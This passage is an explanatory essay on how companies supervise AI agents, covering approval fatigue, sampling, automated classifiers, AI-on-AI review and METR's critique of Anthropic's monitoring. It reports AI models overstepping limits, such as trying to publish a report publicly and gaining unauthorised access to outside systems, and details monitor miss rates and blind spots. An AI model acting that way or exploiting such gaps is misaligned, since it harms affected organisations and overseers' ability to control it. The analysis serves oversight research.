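If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the two people, doing nothing else, can check about a tenth of the 20,000 actions. Checking them all would take 21 people. McKinsey's agents may take fewer actions than this, since a specialised agent can be idle for much of the day.

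*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published about its own staff. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. These agents spent about 80 percent of an interactive session waiting for someone to answer. Reading everything the agents wrote would take more than half the working week, even for non-technical staff. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Fortin writes for a software vendor that offers advice on this problem, but the figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in agents appearing easy to supervise.

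### Ways to stretch attention

Since people can't check everything, companies have to choose what they look at.

**Sampling.** The two supervisors could check 300 random actions a day. Over time this would give a good estimate of how often the agents make errors, but a single day's sample is weak evidence. If 1 percent of all actions were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, so the supervisors could find none on a day with nearly 200. Sampling also protects poorly against a single disastrous action, which has a 1.5 percent chance of being in the sample and has already happened by the time anyone checks it.

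**Alerts on exceptions.** Suppose software flags 90 of the day's 100 errors, but also 2 percent of the 19,900 correct actions. The two supervisors get 488 alerts, of which 398 are false. At two minutes each, the alerts take 976 minutes, slightly more than the supervisors have. They may also start dismissing alerts unread, since about four out of five are false. The ten errors the software didn't flag are probably the ones that look most like normal work.

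A company can require a person's approval only for costly actions, such as large payments, and let agents do others freely, such as sending emails. This uses people where they matter most, but someone has to know in advance which actions are costly. A wrong entry in a price list, for example, causes no immediate loss but affects every order until somebody notices.

A control agent can review all 20,000 actions without getting tired, but it can still miss errors or block actions that were fine. People may be able to check it by testing it on known errors instead of watching it all day.

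### How people approve and interrupt

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than its record justifies, either by following its wrong advice or by overlooking problems it didn't point out. People can also approve requests out of habit after a long run of harmless ones.

The best recent data on such habits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. It used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

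A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because an attentive person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which would do nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

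The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have looked less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify a new product feature. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes for the testers didn't change.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of them may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it suggests that having people oversee the work at a higher level could make better use of them than asking them to approve every step.

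Experienced users already work somewhat like this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which they let the agent work without approving each action but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This is encouraging for someone supervising a few agents but less so for someone supervising 50, because a person has to watch an agent to notice it doing something odd.

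Supervisors can also trust AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers gave radiologists an AI tool that read scans better than two-thirds of them could. On average, the radiologists did no better with it. They often overrode the tool when its confidence was high, and didn't know when to rely on it rather than themselves. Supervisors of agents face the same problem with less information, since a radiologist at least looks at every scan.

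### Losing the skill to supervise

People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to judge whether an agent has done it well. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, notes on the study, points out that supervising Claude well takes technical skills that relying on Claude may erode. One engineer said that when output comes easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These are worries rather than measurements of lost skill.

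The supervisor's skill seems to matter. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of the task succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily.

Claude now writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, and the product's team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Few engineers ever understood all of a large program, but in the past someone had written each part and could usually explain it. The team instead relies heavily on automated review, and one change went through more than fifty rounds of it overnight. No human reviewer would do that many, but the number of rounds doesn't show that the final version was correct.

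### AI that checks AI

AI checking has worked well in some tests. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces the approval requests, uses a classifier, a model that blocks proposed actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total to 943.

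Anthropic also describes cases from its own offices. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead, and the classifier stopped it. In another, the classifier blocked commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. Anthropic chose these examples, but they are the kind of rare, damaging mistake that sampling would probably miss.

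Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

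The classifier still makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and people may be tempted to turn off a check that stops too much good work. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions.

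Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. In the worst case, both miss the same errors, and 10 percent still get through. A checker built on the same model as the agent has learned from the same data, so it may misread an unclear refund policy in the same way. The chief executive agent in Project Vend had this weakness because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it managed.

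Using a different kind of checker reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In the Claude Code experiment, people caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their usual rate of 13.6 percent, they would have caught about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise. A company may gain more from a checker that uses different evidence, such as a bank statement or a fixed spending limit, than from another reader of the same text.

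AI can also search records that no human team could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked.

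Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simpler scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one transcript a minute, a person would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work. Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is a success for AI checking, but because Claude was reviewing other Claude models, the review can't entirely rule out problems that all of them would overlook. The earlier search failed simply because it didn't cover all the relevant records.

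### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic has more expertise in monitoring agents than almost any company that buys them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated review of records after the agents have acted, classifiers that block actions, restricted environments, and reviews of code changes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

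METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had less confidence in the safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's monitoring or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited ability is the main protection, monitoring will have to improve as models become more capable to keep the risk low.

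Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without inspecting the monitoring itself, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's disclosures support some of their doubts. They include an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists, among the report's topics, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An ordinary company could easily make the same kind of mistake by buying a good monitoring tool and failing to connect it to every agent. METR was considering catastrophic harm, a much stricter test than a shop needs for its refunds, but few shops have outside experts looking for the gaps.

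### A limit on adoption, or less supervision

McKinsey concludes that the supply of human oversight will limit how many agents companies use. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce the oversight instead. The idle agents at Anthropic fit McKinsey's conclusion, since people had become the slowest part of the work. But Anthropic then made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August and began extending it to most of its Claude apps in October, which better fits what Kulveit and colleagues expect.

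Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* explains that when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, human review of every command "becomes the bottleneck". With auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions. Business users who adopted it completed about 25 percent more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar automatic review mode, so a company that requires manual approval may soon have many competitors that use automatic review.

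A company can reduce human supervision of its agents without reducing its control over them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. A company that replaces habitual approvals with such a check, and has its staff examine plans and important changes, could end up with better control than before. Removing the approvals without replacing them saves even more time at first, but it also removes whatever protection they gave.

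The choice depends partly on what mistakes cost. At $60 an hour, a 30-second check costs 50 cents, so checking all 20,000 hypothetical actions would cost $10,000 a day. If each of the 100 errors costs the company $20, full review isn't worth it even if people catch every one. At $500 an error, full review could save up to $50,000. But if people catch only 13.6 percent of errors, as the testers did, it would save $6,800, which is less than the review costs. When reviewers miss most errors, removing them can therefore be cheaper even if each error is expensive.
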